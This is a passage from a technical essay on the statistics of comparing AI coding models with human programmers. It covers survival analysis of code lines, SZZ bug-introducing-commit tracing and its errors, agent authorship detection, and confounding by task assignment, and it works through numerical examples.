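Lines also differ in how long a company has tracked them. If its data end on 31 December, it has tracked a line merged in June for six months and a line merged on 1 December for 30 days. Statisticians call a line censored if it is still unmodified when the data end, because the company knows only that it lasted at least that long.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored lines for as long as they were under observation. At each time *t*ᵢ when some lines change, it takes the number that changed, *d*ᵢ, and the number that were still unmodified and under observation just before, *n*ᵢ. The estimated survival at time *t* is

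S(t) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ) over all times *t*ᵢ up to *t*.

In a sample of ten lines, two change on day 10, so the survival estimate falls to 0.8. On day 30, observation ends for three others, which came from a later merge. Five lines remain under observation, and one of them changes on day 60, which lowers the estimate to 0.8 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.64. Excluding the three censored lines would give 4 survivors out of 7, or 57%, which is too low. Counting them as survivors would give 70%, which is too high because it assumes that none of them changed after day 30, when they were no longer observed.

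Raw shares can also mislead in practice. At the end of Xia and Miller's study, 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of human lines were still unmodified, but the hazard ratio was 1.11, a slightly higher modification rate for agents' lines that was not statistically significant. The agents' lines were generally younger, so people had had less time to change them, and the hazard ratio compared lines only within the same project.

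The Cox model, the usual way to estimate a hazard ratio, works through the changes in order. Suppose that 50 of A's lines and 50 of B's are still unmodified. If A's hazard is 1.5 times B's, the probability that the next change falls on one of A's lines is (1.5 × 50) ÷ (1.5 × 50 + 50), or 60%. The model calculates this probability for every change and estimates the hazard ratio as the value that makes the observed sequence most likely. Analysts give each repository its own underlying rate of change so that code is compared only within projects.

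The result is a single ratio for the whole period, but the real ratio may vary with the code's age. In data from Rahman and colleagues, described below, 88.8% of lines from human-supervised agents were unmodified 30 days after the merge, compared with 90.4% of human lines. By the end of the study, people had changed 20.1% of those agents' lines and 25.0% of the human lines. The human lines therefore did better in the first month and the agents' lines did better over the whole study, though neither difference was statistically reliable. Two-week churn and six-month survival can therefore rank A and B differently even when both measures are correct.

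### Following a line through its history

Measuring churn or survival first requires determining whether a line has changed. Git, the version control system most projects use, normally reports a line moved to another file as one deletion and one addition. Gurov matched deleted lines with similar lines added in the same commit and found that 8.3 million of the deleted lines had survived, 1.8 million in another file and 6.5 million in edited form. Counting all of these as deleted would reduce the median lifetime of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3.

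Whether an edited line should count as dead depends on the question. A study of how much of A's work people redo should count edited lines as dead, but not moved ones. Gurov's hand checks suggested that the matching found only about three in four true deaths, though it almost never reported a false one.

Rahman and colleagues compared methods of tracking changes on the same 276,314 lines. One method, which checked whether each line was still at its original line number, recorded changes to 64.5% of human-written lines. Another, which tracked lines through moves and file renames, recorded changes to 29.0%. When one of the researchers checked about 300 lines by hand, only 36% of the changes recorded by the first method were real, compared with 99% for the second. Inserting one line at the top of a file gives every line below it a new number, so tracking by line number may record all of them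 as changed.

Errors can also occur in the analysis after lines have been tracked. About a fifth of the lines in Gurov's data had been rewritten and could no longer be deleted in their original form, but the analysis mistakenly kept counting them as surviving, for almost three years on average. Because longer lines are rewritten more often, this error made them appear less and less likely to be deleted than shorter lines as they aged. After the correction, this difference shrank with age instead. Gurov found the error only by checking the program that loaded the data against the definition in the paper.

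A comparison of A and B should also count small local revisions separately from mass deletions. Gurov used what was known when a line was written to predict which lines in a project would be removed with their file or in a bulk deletion, and did little better than chance (a concordance of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Small local revisions were more predictable, at 0.71. If something about the code itself makes people rewrite it, the effect is more likely to show in local revisions.

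### Why a million lines are not a million observations

If the shop adopts a new formatting tool and one commit restyles 300 of A's lines, an analysis that treats lines as independent counts that single decision as 300 pieces of evidence against A. Lines added in the same commit also tend to be removed at the same time. Among the lines in Gurov's data that were added in one commit and later removed, two thirds were removed in a single later commit.

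The usual remedy is clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation between lines from the same repository. The uncertainty then depends mainly on the number of repositories rather than the number of lines. When Gurov applied them, the confidence intervals became 2.4 to 19 times as wide, and nine of the fifteen effects that had seemed significant no longer were.

Clustering by repository has just as large an effect on comparisons of agents. For the coding agent Devin, Rahman and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.90 against human code, meaning Devin's lines lasted slightly longer. The 95% confidence interval looked conclusive at 0.88 to 0.91 when lines were treated as independent, but clustering by repository widened it to 0.43 to 1.89. That interval is consistent with Devin's lines changing at anywhere from less than half to almost twice the human rate.

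### One dataset, 88 analyses

Studies disagree about how long agents' code lasts. Some found that it lasts longer than human code, others that people change it sooner, and others no difference. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reported a hazard ratio of 0.83 in favour of the agents, but the difference was significant only when every pull request counted equally, whatever its length. In November 2026, Rahman and colleagues studied the same code again to find out how much such results depend on the method.

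The data consist of 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source repositories. Agents opened 1,470 of the pull requests and people opened 1,332. All were merged before August 2025, and the team tracked the lines until the end of that year. It separated Devin, to which programmers hand over whole tasks, from four agents it called human-supervised: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

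The team varied nine choices that anyone running such a study has to make. The table shows how each choice affected the results for Devin. The hazard ratios compare Devin's lines with human-written lines, and a value below 1 means Devin's lines lasted longer.

| Choice | Effect on the result for Devin |
|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.99 by line number, 1.29 by following the line (both on a sample of lines) |
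| Files included | 0.39 with copied-in and machine-generated files, 0.90 without |
| Unit | 0.90 per line, 1.19 per pull request, 1.56 per block of adjacent lines |
| What counts as a change | 0.90 for any edit, 0.85 for edits that alter the code's structure |
| Reason for the change | Keyword rules found different reasons for changing Devin's and human code; language models did not |
| Scope | 0.90 across all repositories, 1.06 within the same ones |
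| Uncertainty | 15 of 22 analyses found earlier changes with independent lines, 3 with clustering |
| Follow-up | 0.90 with at least five months, 1.70 with at least eight |
| Who made the change | Agents made 14% of the commits that changed Devin's code, but 26% of follow-up pull requests within 30 days |

Several of these shifts come from one pull request, to a project called pdfme, which contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines. People changed only 4.8% of those lines. This pull request dominates the result when every line counts equally, but has the same weight as any other when every pull request counts equally. It was too recent to have eight months of follow-up, so requiring that much excluded it. Leaving out this pull request alone moved the ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

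*Will It Survive?* uses an invented example to show why the unit of counting matters. One pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but affects only 1% of the pull requests. A company that wants to know how a typical contribution fares needs the second figure.

The choice of which files to include affected the results almost entirely through the human code. Most of the machine-generated lines in human pull requests belonged to one bundled file that the project routinely rebuilt. People appeared to have changed 46.5% of human lines with such files included and 25.0% without them. Formatting also matters, since about 19% of the edits that altered a line's text changed only its spacing.

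To see how the choices act together, the team ran an analysis for every workable combination of tracking method, set of files, unit, definition of a change and scope. The results of these 88 analyses, or specifications, form a specification curve. Half the analyses cover the human-supervised agents and half cover Devin. The table counts how many found that agents' code lasted longer than human code, how many found no significant difference, and how many found that agents' code changed sooner.

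| Agents and scope | Lines independent: longer / none / sooner | Clustered by repository: longer / none / sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Human-supervised, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

For the human-supervised agents, the estimated hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 specifications, and the choice of method mainly affected the size and significance of the difference. For Devin, a researcher who treated lines as independent could have published a difference in either direction with apparent confidence.

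Because the 88 specifications reuse the same lines, their results are not independent. The team therefore shuffled the pull requests' authorship labels 500 times and refitted every specification each time. For the human-supervised agents, fewer than 1% of the shuffles produced as many "longer" results as the real labels did. For Devin, 35% of the shuffles produced at least three "sooner" results across repositories, so the three found with the real labels are no evidence of a difference.

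The stable result depends largely on GitHub Copilot, the only product whose code lasted significantly longer than human code within repositories (hazard ratio 0.65). The 22 null results for Devin are also weak evidence. Only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so the comparison could reliably detect a difference only if people changed Devin's lines at less than a third, or more than three times, the rate for human-written lines.

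### The published studies on the same data

Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five earlier studies to their data as closely as they could. The re-run of Xia and Miller's design, described earlier for corrective changes, gave an overall hazard ratio of 0.92, again not significantly different from 1.

Popescu and colleagues found that lines added in human commits survived more often than those added by any agent they studied. In the new data, 91.7% of human lines were unmodified after three weeks. The share was lower for Devin (88.6%) and Claude Code (81.8%), but higher for Codex (93.2%) and Copilot (96.1%). When the comparison was made within repositories, only Copilot differed from people, and its code lasted longer. Kraishan measured churn by counting later commits to each pull request's most-changed file. Claude Code had the least churn, and Copilot had less than people.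 The re-run reproduced the result for Copilot but not for Claude Code, and after accounting for differences between repositories, no agent differed significantly from people.

Sawada and colleagues reported that people do about 83% of the maintenance on files created by agents. Repeating their design on the new data gave 88%, so the finding held up well. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' design was harder to repeat because the new data had no verified fixes, so the team counted any change within 30 days instead. The odds of such a change were slightly lower for agents' pull requests than for human ones, but the difference was not significant. Devin's results show how much the mix of projects matters. Overall, people changed 51.7% of Devin's pull requests and 46.0% of human ones within 30 days, but in the 31 repositories that had both, the human ones were more likely to be changed.

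These re-runs show that a difference in method can account for a good part of the disagreement, but they don't show that the original findings were wrong, because the projects and periods differed. Results also vary greatly between projects. In one repository, people changed 17% of the lines written by human-supervised agents and 93% of the lines written by humans. In another, they changed 73% of the lines by such agents and 1% of the human lines.

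### What 12% against 8% would show

In the earlier example, a company finds after six months that people have rewritten 12% of A's lines and 8% of B's. If the rate of rewriting is constant over time, this corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 1.5. Rahman and colleagues' comparison of human-supervised agents with people used 128 shared repositories and could reliably detect an increase only if the ratio was above 1.58. A company with 128 equally varied repositories could therefore easily fail to confirm a real difference of this size. Most companies have fewer repositories, which makes the difference harder to detect even if their models write many lines.

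If the difference holds up within repositories, with careful tracking, no generated files and clustered standard errors, it would show that people replaced a larger share of A's code, or replaced it sooner. This matters because somebody had to read each of those lines and decide what to put in its place. The result would look worse for A if most of the changes were small corrections, made soon after the merge, to code that the company had meant to keep. If most came from deleted prototypes or new features, the 12% difference would be weak evidence about A's quality.

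B's lower churn rate would not show that its remaining code is good, since tangled and unused code remains too. B could also cause more rewriting than A despite the lower rate. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that A writes 20,000 lines for 1,000 tasks and B writes 50,000 for the same tasks. People then rewrite 2,400 of A's lines and 4,000 of B's, which is two thirds more.

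## Bug attribution: from a fix to a change to a model

Bug attribution starts from a fix and works backwards, so unlike a 30-day search for later fixes, it can cover bugs of any age. To compare training objectives, engineers must find the change that introduced the bug, then identify who or what wrote it. If a coding model did, they must also identify its version and what its developers rewarded during training. If each of these three steps were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, engineers would trace only about 73% of bugs to the right objective.

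### How SZZ traces a bug

The standard method for finding the bug-introducing change is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. Suppose the online shop promises free delivery for orders of 50 euros or more, and its records contain these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March | Model A writes the function that sets the delivery fee. It waives the fee if `total > 50`, which leaves out orders of exactly 50 euros. |
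| 2 May | A customer reports paying for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. |
| 4 May | Model B adds a line to the function that writes each fee to a log. |
| 6 May | A programmer corrects the condition to `total >= 50` and rewords the log line. |

SZZ first finds the fix, which here is the commit of 6 May, because its message cites the customer's report. It then lists the existing lines that the fix altered, which are the condition and the log line, and runs git blame to find the commit that last changed each one before the fix. These are the commit of 3 March for the condition and the commit of 4 May for the log line. SZZ drops the commit of 4 May because it came after the customer's report and so can't have caused the problem. That leaves the commit of 3 March, so the bug counts against A.

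The answer is right because the programmer fixed the bug by changing the line that contained it, and nobody had edited that line since A wrote it. Many real bugs don't meet these conditions.

### Where the trace fails

The best evidence on how often SZZ fails comes from the Linux kernel. Since October 2013, its developers have marked bug fixes with a line that begins "Fixes:" and names the commit that introduced the bug. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023) collected 76,046 of these fixes and compared the commits the developers named with those the basic SZZ algorithm identified.

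| Result of basic SZZ | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Found every introducing commit | 57.7% |
| Found some of them | 1.3% |
| Missed: the fix removes or alters no lines | 17.5% |
| Missed: the introducing commit added no lines | 0.5% |
| Missed: the cause is further back in the history of the same line | 4.1% |
| Missed: the cause is elsewhere in the same function | 6.6% |
| Missed: the cause is elsewhere in the same file | 5.2% |
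| Missed: the cause is in a file the fix doesn't touch | 7.2% |

Bugs caused by missing code are the largest group of failures. If a function in the shop divides a bill by the number of parcels without checking for zero, the fix adds a check. It alters no existing line, so SZZ has no earlier change to trace. Researchers call such cases ghost commits. They may be unusually common in the kernel. An earlier study of Apache projects, cited by Lyu and colleagues, found a median of 7.6%.

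Some fixes also contain unrelated edits, which can lead SZZ to the wrong commit. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues, 2021) describes one such fix from a small game. A programmer had simplified a chain of conditions and lost its final "else" branch. The fix restored the branch and also changed two lines unrelated to the bug. SZZ traced those two lines but did not trace the restored branch.

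Bugs are harder still to trace when the cause is in another file. In one kernel case, a developer changed a constant that several files shared, so each file needed a unit conversion, but the developer forgot to add it to one of them. The later fix added the conversion to that file. The commit that introduced the bug had changed only other files, so searching the repaired file's history could not have found it.

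The developers' own answers aren't perfect either. Lyu and colleagues read 383 of the fixes and judged that 81% clearly named the commit that caused the bug. They couldn't tell for 7%, and in most of the rest the named commit was related to the bug in some other way, such as being an incomplete earlier repair.

### Causing a bug and touching the line last

The last commit to change a line may not be the one that introduced the bug. Suppose that on 20 April, before the customer's complaint, model B renames `total` to `order_total` throughout the shop's code. The faulty condition now reads `order_total > 50`, so SZZ attributes the bug to B, although the condition was already wrong before the rename.

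Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, often has this effect. Later versions of SZZ try to skip formatting changes and refactorings, but the tools that recognise refactorings work only for some languages. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, cause a similar problem. Git records the restored lines as new, so the trace can stop at the revert instead of reaching the commit that first added them.

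Searching further back doesn't easily solve the problem, because most commits in a line's history are harmless. Among the kernel bugs whose cause lay deeper in the history of the same line, nearly half dated from the line's first version, but others came from the second-to-last commit or one in between. A tool that returns the whole history will usually include the commit that introduced the bug, along with several harmless ones.

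It can also be unclear what counts as the cause of a bug. One commit may add a faulty line, and another may copy it into the file where it causes a failure. A fault in a function may be harmless until someone calls the function in a new way. *AgentSZZ* (2026), which describes a tracing method based on a language model, suggests running the code at different points in its history to separate commits that introduce a fault from those that only expose it.

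If B's rewrite of the shop's date function kept an old mistake, SZZ would attribute the mistake to B, because B was the last to change the line. If the shop had merged A's special case instead, SZZ would attribute the wrong date in the confirmation e-mail to whoever wrote the shared function, and A's incomplete repair wouldn't be counted. SZZ therefore attributes other people's bugs to a model that reworks existing code, but not to one that works around it.

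### How often the trace is right

Precision and recall measure a tracing method's accuracy. Precision is the share of the commits it flags that introduced the bug, and recall is the share of the bug-introducing commits that it flags. Researchers often combine them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 1 for a perfect method.

For a long time, researchers tested SZZ mainly by checking small samples themselves, in projects they didn't know well. Rosa and colleagues instead used fixes in which programmers had named the commit that introduced the bug. They searched 19.6 million commits for messages such as "fix bug in comparator introduced by", followed by a commit's identifier, and kept 1,930 fixes after checking by hand. They tested nine versions of SZZ on the 1,115 fixes in languages their tools supported. For 311 of these, every version failed. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing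 Commits* (Risse and Böhme, October 2026) reports a large improvement from giving the task to an agent that can search and read old code.

| Test data | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,115 GitHub fixes (Rosa and colleagues) | Basic SZZ | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 1,115 GitHub fixes | SZZ, latest candidate only | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 76,046 Linux fixes (Lyu and colleagues) | Basic SZZ | 0.42 | 0.58 |
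| 76,046 Linux fixes | SZZ, latest candidate only | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 200 Linux fixes (Risse and Böhme) | Basic SZZ | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 200 Linux fixes | SZZ-Agent | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Basic SZZ thus finds well over half of the causes, but most of the commits it flags are wrong. Keeping only the latest candidate raises precision and lowers recall. On the 129 GitHub fixes with a real bug report, the date filter raised the precision of the latest-candidate version only from 0.64 to 0.67. The filter also needs a bug report, and only 11% of the 1,930 fixes referred to one.

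The algorithm used to compare two versions of a file also affects which change is identified as introducing a bug. To list the lines that a fix altered, Git has to match lines in the old file with lines in the new one, and there is often more than one way to do it. Git's default algorithm, Myers, tends to match brackets and blank lines, which are common throughout code. An alternative, Histogram, starts from lines that are rare in the file, such as the one that names a function. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (Nugroho, Hata and Matsumoto, 2019) ran SZZ with both algorithms on ten Java projects. The two led to different bug-introducing changes for 6.0% to 13.3% of fixes, depending on the project. In a manual comparison of their output, Histogram described code changes better in 62.6% of files and Myers in 16.9%.

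An overall score doesn't show which kinds of bug a method can trace. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, November 2026) therefore tests four conventional SZZ tools, in nine configurations, on 279 small artificial histories, each built around a known condition such as a rename, a merge or a missing check. PyDriller, which researchers often use, was right in 161 histories. A rule that always picks the second commit, without looking at the code, was right in 160. Only 97 of the successes were the same, so PyDriller's answers aren't just guesses, and two methods with almost equal totals can have very different abilities.

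None of the nine configurations solved any of the 17 histories in which the bug came from omitted or deleted code. In the 14 of these where the fix only adds code, none returned any commit. Artificial histories can't show how common such bugs are, but in the Linux data about one fix in six removes nothing. Together the two studies show that conventional tools almost always fail to trace a common kind of bug.

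Higo and colleagues also found that changes that improve tracing in some cases tend to worsen it in others. One configuration traced individual tokens (names, numbers and symbols) instead of whole lines. When two commits had each written half of a faulty condition, it identified both, whereas a line-based tool identified only the later one. But when a fix changed `return locked` to `return !locked`, it had nothing to trace, because the fix added a symbol and removed none. It solved 31 histories that the same algorithm failed on when tracing lines, but failed on 23 that the line-based version solved. Another tool solved 156 histories when it traced one step back and 28 at its default setting of three steps, because the extra steps added commits that had not introduced the bug.

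Risse and Böhme's agent avoids the blind spot because it doesn't depend on altered lines. If the usual trace yields no convincing candidate, the agent takes the full history of every file the fix touches and starts at the middle commit. A language model compares the code at that point with the versions before and after the fix and decides whether the bug is already there. The search then continues in the earlier half if it is, or the later half if it isn't, until few enough commits are left to choose from directly. A simpler version, in which the agent skips the halving and searches all the candidates for short pieces of text that point to the bug, did even better. Its F1 score on the Linux data was 0.81, compared with 0.54 for basic SZZ. Memorised answers don't explain the gain, since the first version also scored 0.81 on 100 kernel fixes published after the model's training data ended.

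The first version did worse on 243 bugs from Apache projects, scoring 0.60. It searches only the files that the fix touches, so it can't find a cause in another file. *AgentSZZ*, which lets its agent explore the repository more freely, reports recall gains over earlier methods of up to 300% for such bugs and 60% for ghost commits. Its main remaining error is choosing the wrong commit from several plausible ones.

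Studies of coding agents still use conventional tools. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes with PyDriller and found mostly negligible differences in how often agents' and humans' pull requests introduced bugs. Given PyDriller's failures on SZZBench, this result mainly concerns bugs that people fixed by changing existing lines, so it is weak evidence about whether agents omit more checks than people do.

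### Who wrote the change

Once researchers have found the commit, they need to identify its author. Git stores a name and e-mail address with every commit, but whoever makes the commit can set both, and a model's work is often committed under the name of the programmer who used it. Researchers therefore look for other evidence. Some agents have their own bot accounts, and others end the commit message with a trailer such as "Co-authored-by: Claude". The pull request may also contain signs, such as a branch name that begins with "codex/" or "copilot/". Some tools leave only a settings file in the project, which shows that someone there uses the tool but not which code it wrote.

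Relying on any one of these traces misses most of the activity. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. In data up to October 2025, they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but only 28,154 (3.3%) appeared under the agent's own account. They found 843 commits by OpenAI's Codex. Yet AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests that ends in August 2025, contains 814,522 from Codex and only 5,137 from Claude Code. Comparing the two agents on commits alone, or on pull requests alone, would therefore leave little data on one of them.

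Different traces also capture different kinds of work. Khosravani and Mockus found that agents detected through pull requests seemed mostly to build features, while those detected through commits seemed mostly to do maintenance. If model A opens its own pull requests and model B works inside the programmer's editor, a difference in their traced bugs may partly reflect which of their changes the records captured.

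An explicit label on a commit is usually a reliable sign that the AI tool was involved. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026), two researchers checked 100 commits labeled as involving an AI assistant. They confirmed 99 and could not verify the other one. But they checked the labels against each commit's own records, which doesn't establish who wrote each line.

Rahman and colleagues came closer to answering that question with a random sample of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. One researcher read the commits that changed source files. In 67.1% of the pull requests, the agent had made every substantive change. In another 21.8%, the agent and a person both had, so the agent contributed substantively to 88.9%. A person made all the substantive changes in 6.2%, and the remaining 4.9% were unclear. A second researcher independently labelled 100 of the pull requests, and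 the two agreed closely (kappa = 0.85).

The labels were more accurate for some agents than for others. In the audited pull requests from Rahman and colleagues' survival analysis, Devin had made substantive changes in 98.4% of those with its label, compared with 82.8% for the assistants that work under closer supervision. A bug rate for those assistants therefore includes more bugs that people wrote.

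AI-written code can also be mistaken for human work. In a later check of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman and colleagues estimated that 5.5% contained signs that an AI tool had written the code or the description. Another 21.0% came from automatic programs, mostly ones that update a project's outside packages, although these contributed very few lines of code. The 5.5% is a minimum, since it can't include code pasted from a chatbot. *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that a programmer may also stop an agent from signing commits and keep using it.

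As with mislabelled fixes, random errors in authorship only make two models look more alike, while selective errors can favour one of them. Suppose programmers keep the trailer when they accept B's work unchanged, but commit under their own names when they have to rework it. B's labelled changes would then be the ones that needed no rework, and its bug rate would look too low.

### Changes with several authors

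The 21.8% of pull requests with mixed authorship need a rule for attributing bugs. Say A writes 20 lines for a new voucher page, a programmer rewrites five of them, and B adds a check for expired vouchers. The project then squashes the pull request, combining its commits into one before the merge. Git blame will now show the same commit and author for every line on the page. Squashing is common. Projects had squashed or rebased 2,575 of the 2,794 merged pull requests in Rahman and colleagues' later study (rebasing replays the commits on top of the main code instead of joining them with a merge commit).

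The company could attribute every bug on the page to A, because A got the task. This is simple and treats the pull request as the result of using A, but it also counts mistakes by the programmer and by B against A. The company could instead leave out all mixed changes, but that would discard about a fifth of the data, and probably not at random, since people are more likely to step in when a model is doing badly. If A's users fix its worst work and B's users merge B's worst work unchanged, leaving out the mixed changes makes A look better than it is.

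Keeping the commits from before the squash is better, because each line can then be traced to its own author. This still doesn't settle cases where two edits cause a bug only in combination. For example, the programmer may have correctly changed a variable from euros to cents while B's check still treated it as euros. SZZBench handles such cases by requiring a tool to name every commit whose change was necessary for the failure. To compare models, the company would have to decide in advance whether to count a whole bug or a share of one against each author.

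### From a product to an objective

Even a correct label usually gives only the name of a product, which doesn't identify the training objective of the model that wrote the code. The trailer that Khosravani and Mockus searched for includes the name Claude but no version number. Many coding tools also let users switch between models from different companies, and a tool's maker can replace its model without any visible change in the commits.

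This matters because models change quickly. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that the rate at which agents' pull requests introduced bugs fell significantly between the second and third quarters of the development period, and suggests that better models may be part of the reason. An average over the whole period would combine models trained in different ways, so it would not give the bug rate of any one of them.

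Knowing the version isn't enough either, because a new version may differ in more than its training objective. Only the developer can say that two versions differ solely in their objective, as Xiaomi could for its two versions of MiMo. Outsiders who trace bugs through public repositories can at best compare whole products, without isolating the effect of the objective.

A company that wants to compare A and B should therefore record authorship when the code is written. The log should contain the exact model version, the text the model produced, and a task identifier. Engineers could later match this text to lines in the repository, before and after people edited it. This solves most of the labelling problem for code written inside the company's own tools, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in tracing a fix back to the right line.

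### Equal bug rates that look unequal

A tracing method can be fairly accurate on average and still favour one model. Suppose models A and B each make 10,000 changes and introduce 100 bugs, all of which people find and repair. Of A's bugs, 20 come from missing code, so the repair only adds lines, and 80 come from wrong code. Of B's, 60 come from missing code and 40 from wrong code. The training objectives could cause this difference. Users notice and remove wrong lines during a working session, but they can't remove a missing check, so a reward for kept edits does little to discourage omissions.

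Basic SZZ can't trace bugs whose fixes only add lines. If its recall on the other bugs is 70%, as it was on the Linux fixes that remove at least one line, it correctly attributes 56 bugs to A and 28 to B. A then appears to have caused twice as many bugs as B, although the true numbers are equal.

SZZ also flags changes that didn't introduce the bug, and these errors can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose it wrongly flags 120 changes, one for each bug that came from wrong code. If B tidies a lot of existing code, it is often the last to have changed a line, so perhaps 90 of these changes are B's and 30 are A's.

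| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True bugs | 100 | 100 |
| Bugs from missing code | 20 | 60 |
| Bugs from wrong code | 80 | 40 |
| Bugs that SZZ traces correctly | 56 | 28 |
| Changes that SZZ names wrongly | 30 | 90 |
| Total that SZZ attributes to the model | 86 | 118 |

Now B looks worse. In this example, 41% of the changes that SZZ flags are correctly flagged, about the same as in the Linux data, so the company couldn't detect the problem from SZZ's overall accuracy. The ranking depends on which of the two errors is larger, and both errors depend on how the models write code.

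The company can correct for this if it measures the errors separately for each model. It would take a random sample of fixes and ask maintainers to trace them by hand, without telling them which model wrote what. The sample has to come from the fixes and not from SZZ's answers, because bugs that SZZ can't trace never appear among its answers. The corrected number of bugs is then

corrected bugs = attributed changes × precision ÷ recall.

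Precision is 56 ÷ 86 for A and 28 ÷ 118 for B, and recall is 0.56 and 0.28. Correcting each model's count with its own figures gives 100 for both. Using the average precision and recall of the two models instead would give about 84 for A and 116 for B, almost the same false difference as before. A published accuracy figure for SZZ, or for one of the newer agents, is such an average, so it can't replace the sample.

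## Confounding by usage: who uses which model, for what, under what review

Even if a company knows exactly how many defects each model introduced, its figures could favour the wrong model, because programmers don't assign work to models at random. They may use one model for the payment system and the other for the help pages.

Statisticians map such problems with a causal diagram, in which an arrow leads from each cause to its effect. For models A and B, the main arrows are:

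- task, user, tools and project → which model writes the code
- task, user, tools and project → defects and churn
- model → code → defects and churn
- model → how people prompt, test and review → defects and churn

The company wants to know how the choice of model affects defects and churn. Task difficulty confounds this comparison if programmers choose model A because a task is hard and hard tasks are also more likely to produce defects.

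### How people divide work between models

Programmers tend to save the strongest model for demanding work. Anthropic (2026) found that during one week in February, users of its chatbot chose Opus, its most capable class of model at the time, for 34% of software developers' tasks but only 12% of tutors' tasks. Among API customers, Opus's share rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 in the work's usual hourly wage. Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty, but this pattern suggests that users match the model to the task.

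Some products now choose the model for each task automatically. According to GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026), Copilot's automatic mode weighs factors including the complexity of the requested code and the difficulty of diagnosing a bug. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) announces similar selection for Copilot Chat. Both versions also consider which models are available at that moment. When a model gets a task because another is overloaded, the reason is unrelated to the task's difficulty. If those assignments were recorded, they would allow a fairer comparison of models than the rest of the data.

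Users also differ in experience. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 points after also adjusting for the model, type of use and country. These figures are rough, because Claude judged which conversations had succeeded and the data excluded people who had given up on the product. Still, a model that experienced users prefer would show better results partly because of their skill, including how well they write prompts. Early adopters may also have differed from other people before they started using the tool. *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* cites a two-year study by Stray and colleagues at a large IT organisation, where Copilot users had been more active than non-users even before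 the tool arrived.

The program around the model determines which files the model sees, whether it can run the tests, and when its suggestions appear. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that stopping ignored suggestions from reappearing in Copilot cut dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%, with no change to the model.

The recorded defect rate also depends on the project. An older project often has more tests, which stop some defects before the merge, and more users, who find more of the defects that get through, so its rate could be higher or lower than a new project's. Review habits also vary between projects. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review.

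*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 pull requests by five agents and found that the agents did different mixes of work. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features, so an agent that mostly wrote documentation would tend to have a higher acceptance rate than an equally capable agent that mostly wrote features.

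Separating the types of task also changes how individual agents compare. Overall, projects accepted 77.9% of Codex's pull requests and 61.6% of Devin's. The gap was much wider for bug fixes (83.0% for Codex and 45.6% for Devin), but for changes to tests Devin's acceptance rate was higher (64.7%, against 59.6% for Codex). Only 6 of the 64 comparisons within a type of task were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and 5 of those were for bug fixes.

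### How the better model can look worse

Suppose model A is better than model B at both easy and hard tasks. Programmers have noticed this, so they give A most of the hard ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Defect rate on easy tasks | 2% | 3% |
| Defect rate on hard tasks | 10% | 12% |
| Share of its tasks that are hard | 80% | 20% |
| Overall defect rate | 8.4% | 4.8% |

A's overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%, and B's is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.8%. A looks almost twice as bad as B, although A would be the better choice for any task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

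The company can undo the reversal by applying each model's rates to the same mix of tasks, which statisticians call standardisation. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, A's rate would be 6% and B's 7.5%. If B had received A's actual mix, its rate would have been 10.2%. Standardisation requires both models to have done some tasks of each kind. If programmers never gave B a hard task, the company would have no hard-task rate for B to apply.

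Comparing the models on tasks of similar difficulty also requires the company to know which tasks were hard. Suppose each model does 1,000 tasks, of which 800 are hard for A and 200 for B, and a manager labels each task as easy or hard with 80% accuracy. Then 160 of the 320 A tasks labelled easy are hard, compared with 40 of the 680 for B.

| Manager's label | A's defect rate | B's defect rate |
|---|---|---|
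| Easy | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Hard | 9.5% | 7.5% |

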